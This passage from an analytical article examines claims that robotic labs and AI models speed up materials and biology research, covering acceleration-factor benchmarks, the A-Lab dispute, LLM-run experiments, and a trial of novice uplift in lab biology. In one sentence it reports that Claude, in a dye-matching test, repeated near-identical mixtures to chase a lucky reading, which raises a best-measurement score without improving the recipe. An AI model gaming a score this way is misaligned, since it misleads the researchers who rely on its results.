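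The corrected article also states its standard for success, which is lower than the one chemists normally use when reporting a new compound. A synthesis counts as successful if the target is present in an ordered or partly disordered form, even if the sample also contains prominent by-products. By that standard, Mg₃NiO₄ still qualifies, although the predicted crystal did not form.

This helps explain how the two sides got 63% and 5% from the same data. In many cases they agree that the powder has roughly the intended composition but disagree about whether that counts as a success. They still disagree about the bad fits. Szymanski and colleagues report that in all 36 cases no fit was satisfactory without the target, while Leeman and colleagues had matched many of the same patterns to known compounds. The critique came nearly two years before the re-analysis, so it does not address it.

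### The revised figures

| Count | Targets | Made | Success rate | Made per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original article | 58 | 41 | 71% | 2.4 |
| Corrected article | 57 | 36 | 63% | 2.1 |
| Corrected article, if all four inconclusive compounds formed | 57 | 40 | 70% | 2.4 |
| Leeman and colleagues, correctly identified | 58 | 3 | 5% | under 0.2 |
| Leeman and colleagues, new to science | 58 | 0 | 0% | 0 |

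The daily rates are the counts divided by 17 days. The share of recipes that worked fell from 37% to 30%. The A-Lab ran 353 recipes, or about ten for each target it made.

The 63% success rate is a poor estimate of how often compounds predicted in databases can be made. The group chose compounds that should be stable in air and have readily available ingredients, and many were close relatives of known materials. Szymanski and colleagues found that published recipes worked more often when the target resembled the compound the recipe came from. The A-Lab's targets were therefore easier to make than a random sample from the Materials Project or GNoME would be.

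### What the robots' speed measures

The A-Lab's best-supported number is its throughput. In 17 days it mixed, heated and scanned 353 samples, about 21 a day, with little human help. Nobody disputes this, and Leeman and colleagues praise the robots for taking over labour-intensive steps.

The lab's 2,455 samples over a year and a half average about 4.5 a day, roughly a fifth of the rate in the 17-day run. Time spent on upgrades or other projects may explain some of the gap, but a yearly output calculated from the 17 days would be several times too high.

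Szymanski and colleagues conclude that autonomous research agents "can markedly accelerate the pace of materials research". They did not compare the A-Lab with a human team, so the experiment does not show how much faster it made this stage of research. The furnace capacity suggests that the robots mainly save labour. All 353 samples would fit on 45 trays of eight, and four furnaces each heating one tray a day could heat 68 trays in 17 days. A human team with the same furnaces could have heated as many samples if it could weigh and mix 21 powders a day. The robots also do not shorten the four hours at full temperature. They can, however, start new batches at night and at weekends, when a person would not be there.

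The 17 days also leave out work done before and after the run. The group first had to build the laboratory, train the models and choose the targets, though later runs can reuse most of that work. Afterwards, someone has to identify the powders. If an expert hypothetically took half a day per compound, checking the 40 reported successes would take 20 working days, longer than making them. Leeman and colleagues write that a robotic laboratory may be no faster than a traditional one if people have to do the analysis. The 26 months before the correction are a poor measure of the time this analysis takes, because most of them presumably went on correspondence and review.

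### Better checks

Leeman and colleagues recommend that anyone claiming a new material say how it is new, test known and disordered compounds as alternative explanations, and measure which elements the material contains. Measuring composition would help with cases such as CaNi(PO₃)₄, where XRD can't show whether any calcium entered the crystal. It works best on nearly pure samples, because in a mixture it gives the average of everything present. The A-Lab group measured composition to explain one failure, a sample that contained too little phosphorus. For its successes it relied on XRD, and where it suspected that atoms had mixed, it estimated the composition from the spacing of the layers.

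The correction changed how people judged the results but not how the software had made its decisions during the run. The corrected article says that automated XRD may not conclusively identify the compounds in a mixture but that the software is generally reliable about the main one. It lists electron microscopy, mass spectrometry and better handling of impurities as improvements for the next generation of such laboratories. The A-Lab processed 21 samples a day without these improvements, each of which would add time to every sample.

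## Self-driving laboratories measured against a baseline

Szymanski and colleagues did not compare the A-Lab with a human team. Such comparisons are more common for the narrower task of adjusting a recipe to optimize one measurable property, such as the yield of a reaction. Each experiment produces a number, so a team can search with both the new method and an older one and count how many experiments each needed.

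In a self-driving laboratory, machines carry out the experiments and software uses each result to choose the next one.

### How the software chooses

Most of these laboratories use Bayesian optimisation, which works in four steps:

1. Run a few experiments at random, or spread evenly over the possible recipes.
2. Fit a statistical model to the results. For every untested recipe, the model gives a predicted value and a margin of uncertainty, which is wider for recipes unlike any tested so far.
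3. Score every untested recipe by how much it might improve on the best result so far.
4. Make and measure the recipe with the highest score, add the result to the data and return to step 2.

A common score is the expected improvement, the average of max(0, *y* − *y*₀), where *y* is the recipe's uncertain value and *y*₀ is the best result so far. Suppose the best yield is 50%. The model predicts 52 ± 1% for recipe A and 48 ± 10% for recipe B. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve, the expected improvement is 2.0 points for A and 3.1 for B. The software picks B because, although it will probably yield less than A, it could yield much more.

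The method needs a single fixed workflow and a result that a machine can measure. *Multi-stage Bayesian optimisation for dynamic decision-making in self-driving labs* (2025) points out that researchers therefore have to simplify many real experiments before using it.

Andrew Cooper's team at the University of Liverpool built an early robot chemist, which moves around an ordinary laboratory and operates its instruments. *A mobile robotic chemist* (Burger, Maffettone, Gusev and colleagues, 2020) reported that the robot carried out 688 experiments in eight days, about 86 a day. It was searching for a mixture that uses light to produce hydrogen from water, with Bayesian optimisation adjusting ten variables. The best mixture was six times as active as the initial ones, but 688 random mixtures would probably have improved on them too. Measuring the software's contribution requires a second search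 without it, as a baseline.

### Acceleration and enhancement

Adesiji, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking self-driving labs*, describe two measures for comparing such searches. The acceleration factor counts how many experiments each method needs to reach the same result:

AF = *n*(reference) / *n*(algorithm)

The enhancement factor compares the best results after the same number of experiments:

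EF = *y*(algorithm) / *y*(reference)

The table gives invented yields for a search by Bayesian optimisation and a random one.

| Experiments so far | Best yield, Bayesian optimisation | Best yield, random | EF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 48% | 1.25 |
| 20 | 66% | 54% | 1.22 |
| 60 | 68% | 60% | 1.13 |

Random sampling needs 60 experiments to reach a yield of 60%, and the algorithm needs 10, so the acceleration factor is 6. The enhancement factor, which compares the best yields after the same number of experiments, never exceeds 1.25. Both factors describe the same two searches, and a press release would probably quote the larger one.

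The acceleration factor also depends on how good the result must be. If a share *q* of all recipes is good enough, the chance that *n* random experiments all miss is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. Random sampling has a 50% chance of finding a recipe in the top 1% after 69 experiments, and one in the top 0.1% after 693. An algorithm that found the first in 15 experiments and the second in 25 would have acceleration factors of 4.6 and 28.

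Adesiji and colleagues review a search for tough 3D-printed structures in which Gongora and colleagues compared Bayesian optimisation with a grid of 600 designs, each tested three times. The acceleration factor, based on the number of experiments needed to reach a threshold, was 18 when the threshold was the best design on the grid and 56 when it was the algorithm's own best design. The enhancement factor was 1.2.

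Low enhancement factors are common because the material sets a limit. If the best possible recipe is 1.5 times as good as the median one, no method can have an enhancement factor much above 1.5 against random sampling. The factors in the survey that describe the property itself range from 1 to 2. Some researchers use the same term for the number of good recipes found, which gives figures as high as 23.

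### What the published comparisons show

Adesiji and colleagues found 111 papers on self-driving laboratories, but only about 40% of them tried to measure the benefit. The reported acceleration factors range from 1.3 to 100, with a median of 6. Across the 33 cases the survey lists, the factors differ by reference method.

| Reference method | Cases | Median acceleration factor | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
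| Random sampling | 19 | 5 | 2–100 |
| Grid or other evenly spread sample | 6 | 35 | 2.5–61 |
| Another algorithm | 6 | 6.5 | 1.4–20 |
| People | 2 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| All | 33 | 6 | 1.3–100 |

Adesiji and colleagues conclude that self-driving laboratories are on average six times faster than random sampling, but 6 is the median across all four kinds of comparison. The median for comparisons with random sampling alone is 5.

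Researchers carried out real experiments for both searches in only seven of the 33 cases. In 19 others, software searched existing measurements, and the remaining seven used computer models. The factor of 100 comes from a simulated search for conductive palladium films, in which 100 steps of Bayesian optimisation did as well as 10,000 random steps.

Selective publication probably raises the median further, since most of the 111 papers contain no comparison. According to NC State, Abolhasani, who works on these laboratories, wants every team to report its software's performance against a baseline, the precision of its measurements and the amount of material it uses.

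Adesiji and colleagues found that the acceleration factor tends to grow with the number of variables. A recipe with three variables and ten settings for each has 1,000 possible versions, and one with six variables has a million. Most randomly chosen experiments test poor recipes, while an algorithm can learn which variables matter. But the pattern in their list is weak. The median acceleration factor is 2.5 for the seven cases with up to three variables, 10 for the 13 cases with four, and 7.4 for the 13 with five or more. The materials, algorithms and thresholds also differ from case to case, so we can't tell from the list how much of the variation comes from the number of variables.

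The enhancement factor peaked at about 10 to 20 experiments per variable and then declined, because random sampling slowly catches up. The mobile robot ran 69 experiments per variable. If it followed the survey's pattern, the choice of algorithm mattered most in roughly the robot's first two days.

Chemists don't choose experiments at random, so a competent person is a more useful baseline, but there is little evidence of this kind. Nakayama and colleagues ran a test in which the only variable was the temperature of a synthesis. Human experts found the best temperature in 13 or 14 trials, and Bayesian optimisation found it in ten once the researchers had chosen suitable settings for the algorithm. The acceleration factor was therefore 1.3, though with only one variable it would probably be low against any sensible baseline. The survey's other comparison with people used random sampling rather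 than an optimiser.

Shields and colleagues ran a harder test, in which 50 expert chemists and an algorithm chose conditions for a reaction with ten variables. After five experiments, the chemists' yields were 15% higher than the algorithm's. By the 15th experiment the algorithm had overtaken them on average, and within 50 it found the best conditions, which none of the chemists did. The acceleration factor was therefore below 1 for a modest yield and above 1 for an excellent one. If the laboratory ran one experiment a week, the experts would stay ahead for at least the first five weeks.

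### Language models that choose the experiments

Since 2025, some laboratories have used large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to replace or supervise Bayesian optimisation. Few of these projects include a control. Qin, Wu and colleagues (2026) included one in *A Physical Testbed for Self-Driving Laboratories*, which used a deliberately simple task. A robot mixed red, yellow and blue dye with water, and an instrument measured how much light the mixture absorbed at three wavelengths. The software had 48 attempts to match a target. The researchers ran the same three targets with Bayesian optimisation and with Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic language model that could also write and run its own analysis programs.

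| Target | Attempts, Bayesian optimisation | Attempts, Claude | Acceleration factor | Lowest error, Bayesian optimisation | Lowest error, Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | 10 | 2.1 | 0.0055 | 0.0030 |
| 2 | 34 | 23 | 1.5 | 0.0040 | 0.0081 |
| 3 | not within 48 | 11 | over 4.4 | 0.0292 | 0.0100 |

Claude matched every target in fewer attempts, but on target 2 Bayesian optimisation ended with half Claude's error. The researchers ran each method only once per target, so both results depend partly on luck. Bayesian optimisation's first 12 mixtures were random, and Claude finished targets 1 and 3 within 12 attempts, so a shorter random start might have narrowed the gap. Late in each run, Claude repeated almost identical mixtures to try for a lucky reading, which can improve a score based on the best measurement without improving the recipe.

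*Compressing the Validation Bottleneck* (2026) describes a 2025 test in which Gupta and colleagues gave language-model agents random results in place of real ones and found that the agents were insensitive to the feedback. Such agents rely on what they learned in training. Qin and colleagues ruled this out for their task by calling the ingredients *x* and the measurements *y* and not telling Claude that the task involved colour, so it had to learn from the results.

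Language models can also set up and supervise Bayesian optimisation. *La Agente Óptima* (2026) describes a system in which the optimiser works alone until something needs interpretation. In a five-day run, the system raised the yield of a chemical process from 30% to 59% over 23 experiments. In another run, it detected and corrected a faulty measurement but ended just outside its target. The rise in yield, like the mobile robot's sixfold gain, is measured from the starting point.

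### GPT-5 and the cost of making a protein

OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, which builds robotic laboratories, ran a much larger project. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues describe how OpenAI's language model GPT-5 looked for a cheaper way to make a fluorescent protein by cell-free synthesis, a method that doesn't use living cells. It combines lysate (the contents of broken-up bacteria), DNA that encodes the protein, and other ingredients.

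GPT-5 designed plates of 78 recipes, with four copies of each, and a program rejected designs that the robots couldn't carry out. The robots in Boston then mixed the ingredients, usually left them to react for 20 hours and measured the glow. GPT-5 used the results to design the next round. After six rounds and 29,527 recipes, the cheapest recipe made the protein for $422 a gram, 40% less than the published record of $698. It also yielded 27% more protein per litre of mixture.

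That record came from Olsen and colleagues in Michael Jewett's laboratory at Stanford University. *Design-driven optimization of low-cost reagent formulations* describes their conventional method, which used a statistical plan to test ingredients in combination across more than 1,200 recipes. Smith and colleagues report first beating the record in their fourth round, after 12,744 recipes. Measured in experiments, that is an acceleration factor of about 0.1. The comparison is harsh, because GPT-5 began without any example recipes and robots make each experiment cheap, but it shows that the project succeeded because of its high throughput.

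It is hard to tell how much GPT-5 contributed. Smith and colleagues report no parallel search by Bayesian optimisation, random sampling or a human team on the same robots. They took the record recipe's cost and yield from its publication, so differences between the two laboratories' lysates could explain part of the gap. Before the fourth round, people improved the DNA and the lysate and, at the same time, gave GPT-5 internet access, data analysis tools and the paper by Olsen and colleagues. Results then jumped.

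The accounts also suggest that much of the saving came from the robots' protocol. At $422 a gram and 3.04 grams a litre, a litre of the new mixture costs about $1,280, against $1,676 for the old one. Lysate and DNA make up over 90% of the old cost, so even if all the other ingredients were free, they would account for less than $170 of the almost $400 difference. The rest must come from using less lysate and DNA. Ginkgo's staff wrote the protocol, which by default sets the same reduced amounts of both for every reaction. GPT-5's recipes still had to produce more protein from less lysate, which is an achievement, although the better lysate may have helped.

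The closest thing to an independent check is Jewett's opinion. *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark* (Buntz, 2026) reports that he called the new recipe "broadly similar" to his own and said it was difficult to know how much his published work had helped. However, GPT-5 had suggested one of the central ideas, replacing expensive building blocks of RNA with cheaper ones, before it received his group's paper. When Smith and colleagues tried one of the top recipes on 12 other proteins, it produced six of them in amounts visible in a standard test. The recipe is now on sale, according to Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology*, so other laboratories can test it.

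### Fewer experiments and fewer days

The acceleration factor measures the reduction in experiments, which may not shorten lead time. If a laboratory runs its experiments in rounds, the search takes the number of rounds multiplied by the length of a round. Random sampling needs only one round, because no experiment depends on another. Suppose a reaction takes a day and a plate holds 96 reactions. Random sampling could test 96 recipes in one day, while an algorithm that needed only 16 but chose them one at a time would take 16 days. The algorithm would have an acceleration factor of 6 despite taking 16 times as long. Choosing recipes in batches, as the mobile robot and GPT-5 did, reduces this problem but gives the software fewer chances to learn from results.

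Choosing experiments faster saves little time once machines run them. In the dye experiment, Claude took 19 seconds to choose a mixture and Bayesian optimisation took 16, while the robot needed about four and a half minutes to make and measure it. Claude needed 11 fewer attempts on target 1, which saved less than an hour.

OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) describes iteration as the bottleneck in much of life science. In the protein project, GPT-5 took about an hour to analyse one round and design the next. Six rounds, each with an hour of planning and a 20-hour reaction, would fit into a week, but the project took six months. Scientific American gives two months, which covers only the last three rounds. Smith and colleagues don't break down the rest of the time, but each round contained dozens of plates, and the robots handled fewer than three a day on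 average. People also reformulated ingredients that the machines dispensed unevenly and bought new ones that GPT-5 had proposed.

Broader claims of speed often leave out the baseline. Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* reports that the A-Lab now runs experiments at roughly 100 times the speed of a human researcher. If that refers to the 21 samples a day the A-Lab made during its 17-day run, the human would be making about one sample every five days.

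The acceleration factor also omits work before, during and after the search:

- **Building the laboratory.** Cooper told Chemistry World that adding an instrument to a fixed automated system can take a year. Ginkgo is building a laboratory with 97 robots for the US Department of Energy, which expects it to open by 2030. A laboratory that serves many projects spreads this time among them, and since March 2026 Ginkgo has let outside researchers send experiments to its robots from $39 a run.
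- **Defining the goal.** People at OpenAI and Ginkgo discussed several problems before choosing protein synthesis, then decided what to measure and which ingredients to allow. Adesiji and colleagues note that comparisons often leave out the experiments that researchers need to set the limits of the search.
- **Maintenance.** When a rack jams at night in the A-Lab, the work stops and a graduate student gets an alert, then tries to fix the fault from home.
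- **Confirming results.** GPT-5's cheapest recipe made 0.29 grams of protein a litre in the small wells the robots used for screening, and 3.04 in the larger tubes that people tested by hand. Of the six best recipes, the one with the highest yield in the small wells came fifth in the tubes, although its readings in the wells varied widely.

The time needed to prepare a search and confirm its result can outweigh the time an algorithm saves. Suppose a team spends 60 days preparing and 30 days confirming the result, and runs one experiment a day. Cutting the search from 120 random experiments to 20 chosen by an algorithm reduces the total from 210 days to 110, so an acceleration factor of 6 makes the project 1.9 times as fast. If the team could run all 120 random experiments in a single day, the project would take 91 days, 19 fewer than with the algorithm choosing one experiment a day.

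## From a new compound to a usable material

A self-driving laboratory usually stops at a recipe or a few grams of powder. Turning that into a material a manufacturer can use takes several more kinds of work. In the cases with dated records, this work took far longer than choosing the composition.

### What follows a first synthesis

Researchers first measure the property they want. For a solid battery electrolyte, the layer that lets charged atoms (ions) pass between the two electrodes, that is mainly conductivity. Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Accelerating computational materials discovery with artificial intelligence and cloud high-performance computing*, pressed 110 milligrams of powder into a pellet between two steel electrodes and calculated its conductivity from its response to a small alternating voltage. They let the pellet rest for two hours at each temperature before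 taking a reading, so a set of measurements takes about a day.

The material must then be made in a useful form and quantity. *Materials Innovation Case Study*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), follows Ferrium M54, a steel from the alloy designer QuesTek. QuesTek melted small samples itself, one partner made a 1,500-pound batch, and another made 12-ton batches. New problems appeared at full size. A machining company had practised on steel with a Rockwell hardness of 40, but the real parts had a hardness of 54 and thin walls, which made them vibrate during cutting.

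Researchers next test the material in a device, since an electrolyte that conducts well alone may react with the electrodes. Ageing tests follow, which are hard to shorten. A thousand charging cycles of two hours each take 83 days. Engineers can speed up slow chemical decay by heating the sample. If the decay has an energy barrier of 0.5 electronvolts, it runs about eight times faster at 60 °C than at 25 °C, so ten years of ageing take about 15 months. But heat can also start reactions that do not occur in normal use. Simulation offered little help when the Materials Genome Initiative began. The National Science and Technology Council wrote in 2011 that researchers could measure atomic vibrations lasting picoseconds but could not predict from them how a material would wear down over years.

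Finally, customers or regulators have to accept the material. To list an alloy's guaranteed strength in the standard US aerospace handbook, a company has to produce ten separate lots.

### A steel, a glass and a battery

NIST published month-by-month histories of two materials developed with computer models before the current AI tools. M54 was used for the hook shank of the US Navy's T-45 training jet, the arm whose hook catches a cable on an aircraft carrier's deck. Corning's Gorilla Glass 3 covers phone screens.

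| Stage | What it covers | M54 steel, months | Gorilla Glass 3, months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | from a stated need to a chosen composition | 8 | 4 |
| Development | samples, scale-up and a method for making it | 28 | 7 |
| Manufacturing | production trials and specifications | 54 | 3 |
| Deployment | adaptation and first use in a product | 16 | 7 |
| Whole path | | 108 | 22 |

The stage lengths are approximate, and those for M54 overlap or leave gaps, so they do not add up exactly. If software had designed the materials instantly, the whole path would have been 1.08 times as fast for M54 and 1.22 times as fast for the glass.

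Some of M54's delays had little to do with science, because QuesTek had to wait for a slot in another company's production schedule and for the next round of Navy funding. Modelling saved time after the design stage. QuesTek used data from three production batches to predict the strength values that normally require ten. These predictions gave the Navy enough confidence to pay for three hook shanks before the steel was in the handbook.

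NIST attributes the fast development of Gorilla Glass 3 partly to Corning's experience with two earlier versions and its control of almost every step of the process. Corning melted more than 50 candidate compositions in small crucibles, then went straight to a production-scale tank, so customers tested glass made the same way as the final product. Phone makers also did not require certification, which can take a year or more for structural materials.

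The lithium-ion battery took longer than either, with 15 years between the first paper on a working rechargeable lithium battery in 1976 and Sony's launch. During that time, according to *History of the lithium-ion battery*, companies tried and failed to sell rechargeable batteries with a metallic lithium electrode. One of these batteries took several hours to charge, because faster charging would have worn out the lithium. Sony succeeded with a carbon electrode that holds lithium inside. Most of the 15 years therefore went into finding a different combination of materials, which is harder to plan than scaling up a known one.

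### Where the 10 to 20 years come from

The usual figure is based on a small set of examples. A slide from a White House talk on the Materials Genome Initiative shows the gap between discovery and application for Teflon, Velcro, titanium, polycarbonate, lithium-ion batteries and other 20th-century materials. It credits a 1995 *Technology Review* article by T. W. Eagar and M. King, which gave nine examples of gaps of about 20 years, the earliest from the 19th century.

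Nine slow cases cannot establish an average, and fast ones are easy to find. Neodymium magnets, discovered in 1984, went into commercial production in 1986. A solder of tin, silver and copper, invented in 1994, became the world standard for electronics in 2006 after governments moved to ban lead. Both replaced materials that manufacturers already used, so demand for them already existed. Many of the slower materials had new properties that no existing product used.

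The end point also varies. The Council's estimate of 10 to 20 years ends at first use. The National Academies' *Setting the Scene* gives 15 to 20 years to widespread adoption, compared with two to five years for a consumer product. Another National Academies report cites an analysis in which one material takes at least a decade, and typically as much as 25 years, to replace another completely. M54's development time could be given as about four years to its first sale, seven to formal qualification or nine to the first full set of hook shanks.

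NIST also counts from when someone states a need for a material, whereas Eagar's examples start at a discovery, which may come years before anyone has a use for it. NIST's *Quantitative Benchmark for Time to Market (QBTM) for New Materials Innovation* (2016) notes that much of the variation between projects lies in this vague early period. The nine years for M54 and the 20 for Teflon are therefore not directly comparable.

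### Microsoft and PNNL's battery electrolyte

In January 2024 Microsoft and the US government's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) announced a new solid electrolyte. Most lithium-ion batteries today use a flammable liquid electrolyte, and a solid one could be safer. Chen and colleagues describe the search, which began by swapping elements in known crystals to generate candidates.

| Filter | Main method | Candidates left |
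|---|---|---|
| None | element swaps in known crystals | 32,598,079 |
| Predicted to be stable | machine learning | 589,609 |
| Enough lithium, and an electrical insulator | machine learning | 8,795 |
| Withstands a battery's voltage | machine learning | 583 |
| Stability confirmed, and lithium moves easily | DFT and simulated atomic motion | 147 |
| Cheap, soft and light | excluded elements and predicted properties | 23 |
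| Composition not reported before | comparison with known compounds | 18 |

The whole search took under 80 hours on about 1,000 virtual machines, but Chen and colleagues do not report the time for each step. According to *AI hunts for a solid electrolyte for Li-ion batteries*, a trade news report, AI models used 90% of the computing time. If the machines were equally busy throughout, the AI steps took up to 72 hours and the physics steps up to eight. This is consistent with Microsoft's statement that finding the half-million stable materials took a few days.

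Chen and colleagues write that the search also "rediscovered a decade's worth of collective knowledge" about electrolytes, mainly which families of compounds withstand high voltages. But the crystal data and training calculations it used were compiled up to 2021 and 2022 and already contained much of that decade's work. A fairer test would use only data from before the decade began. The filters would also have rejected most known electrolytes, including Li₁₀GeP₂S₁₂, one of the best conductors. The search covered only ordered crystals, although fast lithium conductors are often disordered.

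PNNL's chemists tried to make four of the predicted compounds. Three attempts produced the same well-known form of Li₃YCl₆ instead of the predicted crystal. The fourth compound, Na₂LiYCl₆, matched its prediction. Its predicted structure was that of a known compound, Na₃YCl₆, with lithium replacing a third of the sodium. It was also the closest to the convex hull, at 15 meV per atom above it, compared with 24 to 39 meV for the others. Science News' *Artificial intelligence helped scientists create a new type of battery* reports that the researchers chose a material related to ones they already knew how to make.

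The new compound conducts poorly. At 100 °C, Chen and colleagues measured 2.2 × 10⁻⁶ siemens per centimetre (S/cm), compared with 6.0 × 10⁻⁸ S/cm for Na₃YCl₆. That is a 37-fold gain, though they describe it as more than two orders of magnitude. Their simulation had predicted 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ S/cm at room temperature, several thousand times the value of about 3 × 10⁻⁸ S/cm extrapolated from the measurements. Gaps between the grains of the pressed powder may explain part of the difference, since the simulation assumes a perfect crystal.

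Li₁₀GeP₂S₁₂ reaches about 10⁻² S/cm at room temperature, more than 4,000 times the new compound's value at 100 °C. The voltage lost in an electrolyte is

*V* = *jd*/*σ*

where *j* is the current per unit area, *d* the thickness and *σ* the conductivity. For a layer 50 micrometres thick carrying one milliampere per square centimetre, Li₁₀GeP₂S₁₂ loses half a millivolt. Na₂LiYCl₆ at 100 °C loses 2.3 volts, more than half of what a typical lithium cell supplies. A prototype can still work at a much smaller current or with a version containing more lithium, which conducts better. The attraction is that Na₂LiYCl₆ contains a third as much lithium as Li₃YCl₆, and sodium is cheap.

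PNNL (2024) confirms that going from the list of candidates to a working battery took less than nine months. It calls this "a blink of an eye compared with traditional methods" but doesn't say how long those methods take. Science News reports that going from synthesis to battery took about six months. The 80 hours of computing were about 1% of the nine months, so a faster computer would have saved almost no time. Choosing 23 materials by hand could have taken years, but nobody ran that comparison.

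PNNL said the compound needed further optimisation to compete with published benchmarks, and GeekWire reported that the prototypes needed more tests and improvements. The June 2026 review *Breaking Bottlenecks in Solid Electrolyte Discovery with Large Artificial Intelligence Models* still uses the 2024 work as its example of AI-guided screening. It recommends feeding laboratory results back into the models, which would have been relevant here because three of the four syntheses did not produce the predicted crystal.

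### Microsoft's data-centre coolant

Microsoft reported a similar case in May 2025, involving a liquid for immersion cooling, in which servers sit in a fluid that does not conduct electricity. Many such fluids contain PFAS, chemicals that persist in the environment. Microsoft said its Microsoft Discovery software had found a PFAS-free candidate in about 200 hours, and that chemists had then made it in under four months, with properties close to the predictions.

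Two hundred hours is just over eight days, so synthesis may have taken more than ten times as long as the search. A coolant also must not damage circuit boards, seals and plastics over years of contact, and a chemical company has to produce it by the ton. The announced times don't include testing for such damage or scaling up production. Like PNNL's comparison, Microsoft's comparison with "months or years" of conventional searching lacks a baseline.

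### AI-proposed materials in commercial use

Computer-designed materials, including M54 and Gorilla Glass 3, have been on sale for more than a decade. Their designers relied on physics-based models, company databases and experience, an older approach than the one behind GNoME and MatterGen.

None of the materials from learned models described so far is known to have become a commercial product. The A-Lab's compounds and MatterGen's TaCr₂O₆ were laboratory samples, the electrolyte reached a prototype battery, and the coolant was a prototype fluid. As of late 2026, no AI-proposed material has been proven a commercial success, but a small or undisclosed success is possible, since a company can sell a material without revealing how it found it.

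The companies founded to produce such materials are young. Lila Sciences was founded in 2023 and Periodic Labs, co-founded by GNoME's Ekin Dogus Cubuk, in 2025. M54 took about four years to reach its first sale. At that pace, neither company would be selling a material yet, even one designed in its first month. Gorilla Glass 3 took 22 months, which would have given Lila enough time, but Corning already had the factories, the customers and two earlier versions. Orbital Materials, founded in 2022 by a former DeepMind researcher, has had more time. In December 2024 it announced an agreement with Amazon Web Services to test a carbon-capturing material in a data centre. A pilot like this can show whether a material works outside the laboratory, but it comes before regular sales.

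### Did the Materials Genome Initiative halve the time?

Nobody appears to have measured it. In 2016, five years after the launch, the NIST benchmark report said the goal was difficult to measure without first knowing how long new materials then took to develop, and it found no consistent method for timing them. It proposed the four stages in the table above and applied them to M54 and the glass.

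QuesTek chose M54's composition in 2007, four years before the Initiative's launch, and first sold the alloy at about the time of the launch, so M54 cannot count as a result of the Initiative. It is nevertheless probably the Navy aircraft alloy that Friedersdorf and Warren mention among the examples of faster deployment. Its success supports the methods the Initiative promoted, but does not show what the Initiative itself added.

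Compared with a baseline of 10 to 20 years, M54 was 1.1 to 2.2 times as fast and the glass was 5 to 11 times as fast, although the glass was a third-generation product.

Later reviews do not include the missing measurement. The National Academies committee studied only the National Science Foundation's part of the programme. Friedersdorf and Warren report a cultural change, with modellers and experimenters now working in the same teams. They also write that gathering experimental data remains the critical bottleneck for computer-aided design, even for metals. For polymers, the models are often too immature for engineers to use.

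The programme's managers could test this directly and fairly easily by recording when each funded project, including those that stopped, entered and left each of NIST's four stages. Following projects through all four stages would take 10 to 20 years, but the early stages would give results within a few years.

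## Studies of scientists and laboratories that use AI

A randomised trial avoids the baseline problems of company timelines because participants get access to AI at random. Such trials are rare in laboratories where people handle real cells and chemicals. The largest one tested beginners, because its organisers wanted to know whether chatbots help untrained people do biological work that could be misused.

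### A randomised trial with beginners

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of 153 people in the Boston area. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks' experience of the relevant techniques. They worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to have the internet and the leading language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to have the internet with AI tools blocked. Everyone took the same four-hour course on using language models before being assigned to a group, and the staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

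The five tasks together modelled the work of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The main outcome was completing the three core tasks, which were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus.

| Outcome | Language models and internet | Internet only | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 0.79 |
| Succeeded at growing cells, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 |
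| Succeeded at growing cells, those who attended at least 35 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 |

Only nine people completed the core tasks, so the main result is very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for its ratio is 0.24 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming that about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group would succeed. Experts and experienced forecasters, surveyed separately, had predicted 12% and 27%. Because so few people in the internet group succeeded, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

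The result for growing cells is stronger. It narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance among all participants (*p* = 0.059) and meets it among those who kept attending (*p* = 0.025). But the second comparison is no longer fully random, because participants chose whether to keep attending, and testing several tasks makes it more likely that one result appears significant by chance.

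After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues fitted a statistical model to all five tasks at once. They estimated that AI makes a beginner 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. For the three core tasks together, the observed ratio was 0.79, but the model's estimate is 1.32 because it also uses the better results for single tasks. Both estimates compare chances of success and do not measure time saved.

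In the trial, the AI group succeeded at growing cells about six days earlier on average than the internet group, but times for the other tasks did not differ significantly. Such averages usually count people who never succeed as taking the whole study period. If this one did, part of the six-day difference comes from more people in the AI group succeeding. AI users also placed their first orders for materials sooner, but they ordered the right materials no more often.

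Wrong advice explains part of this. The models gave participants usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but often gave them incorrect sequences and ingredients for assembling DNA. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a reanalysis of the participants' chats by SecureBio and RAND, also found frequent errors and reports that models from 2026 give more accurate advice. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, above any single language model, which suggests that beginners also needed to see how the work is done.

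AI helps beginners far more with tasks done on a computer than with laboratory work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested novices on eight sets of biology problems and found that those with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. On three of the four sets that had expert scores, novices with AI did better than experts who had used only the internet. The 4.16 figure is for accuracy on problems and the 1.42 figure is for success in the laboratory, so the difference between them does not show exactly how much less AI helps with laboratory work.

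The forecasts are about experienced scientists, but the trial provides little evidence about them. They may gain less from AI because they already know the procedures, or more because they can spot a wrong answer. Hong and colleagues suggest the second explanation for reports of AI helping trained researchers. R&D World's *For AI co-scientists to scale, scientists have to trust them* reports a spring 2026 survey of 300 industry leaders by the Pistoia Alliance, in which 54% saw AI delivering value in regulatory submissions and reporting, and 1% saw it doing so in the wet lab. These are opinions, and managers may not notice a modest gain in their laboratories.

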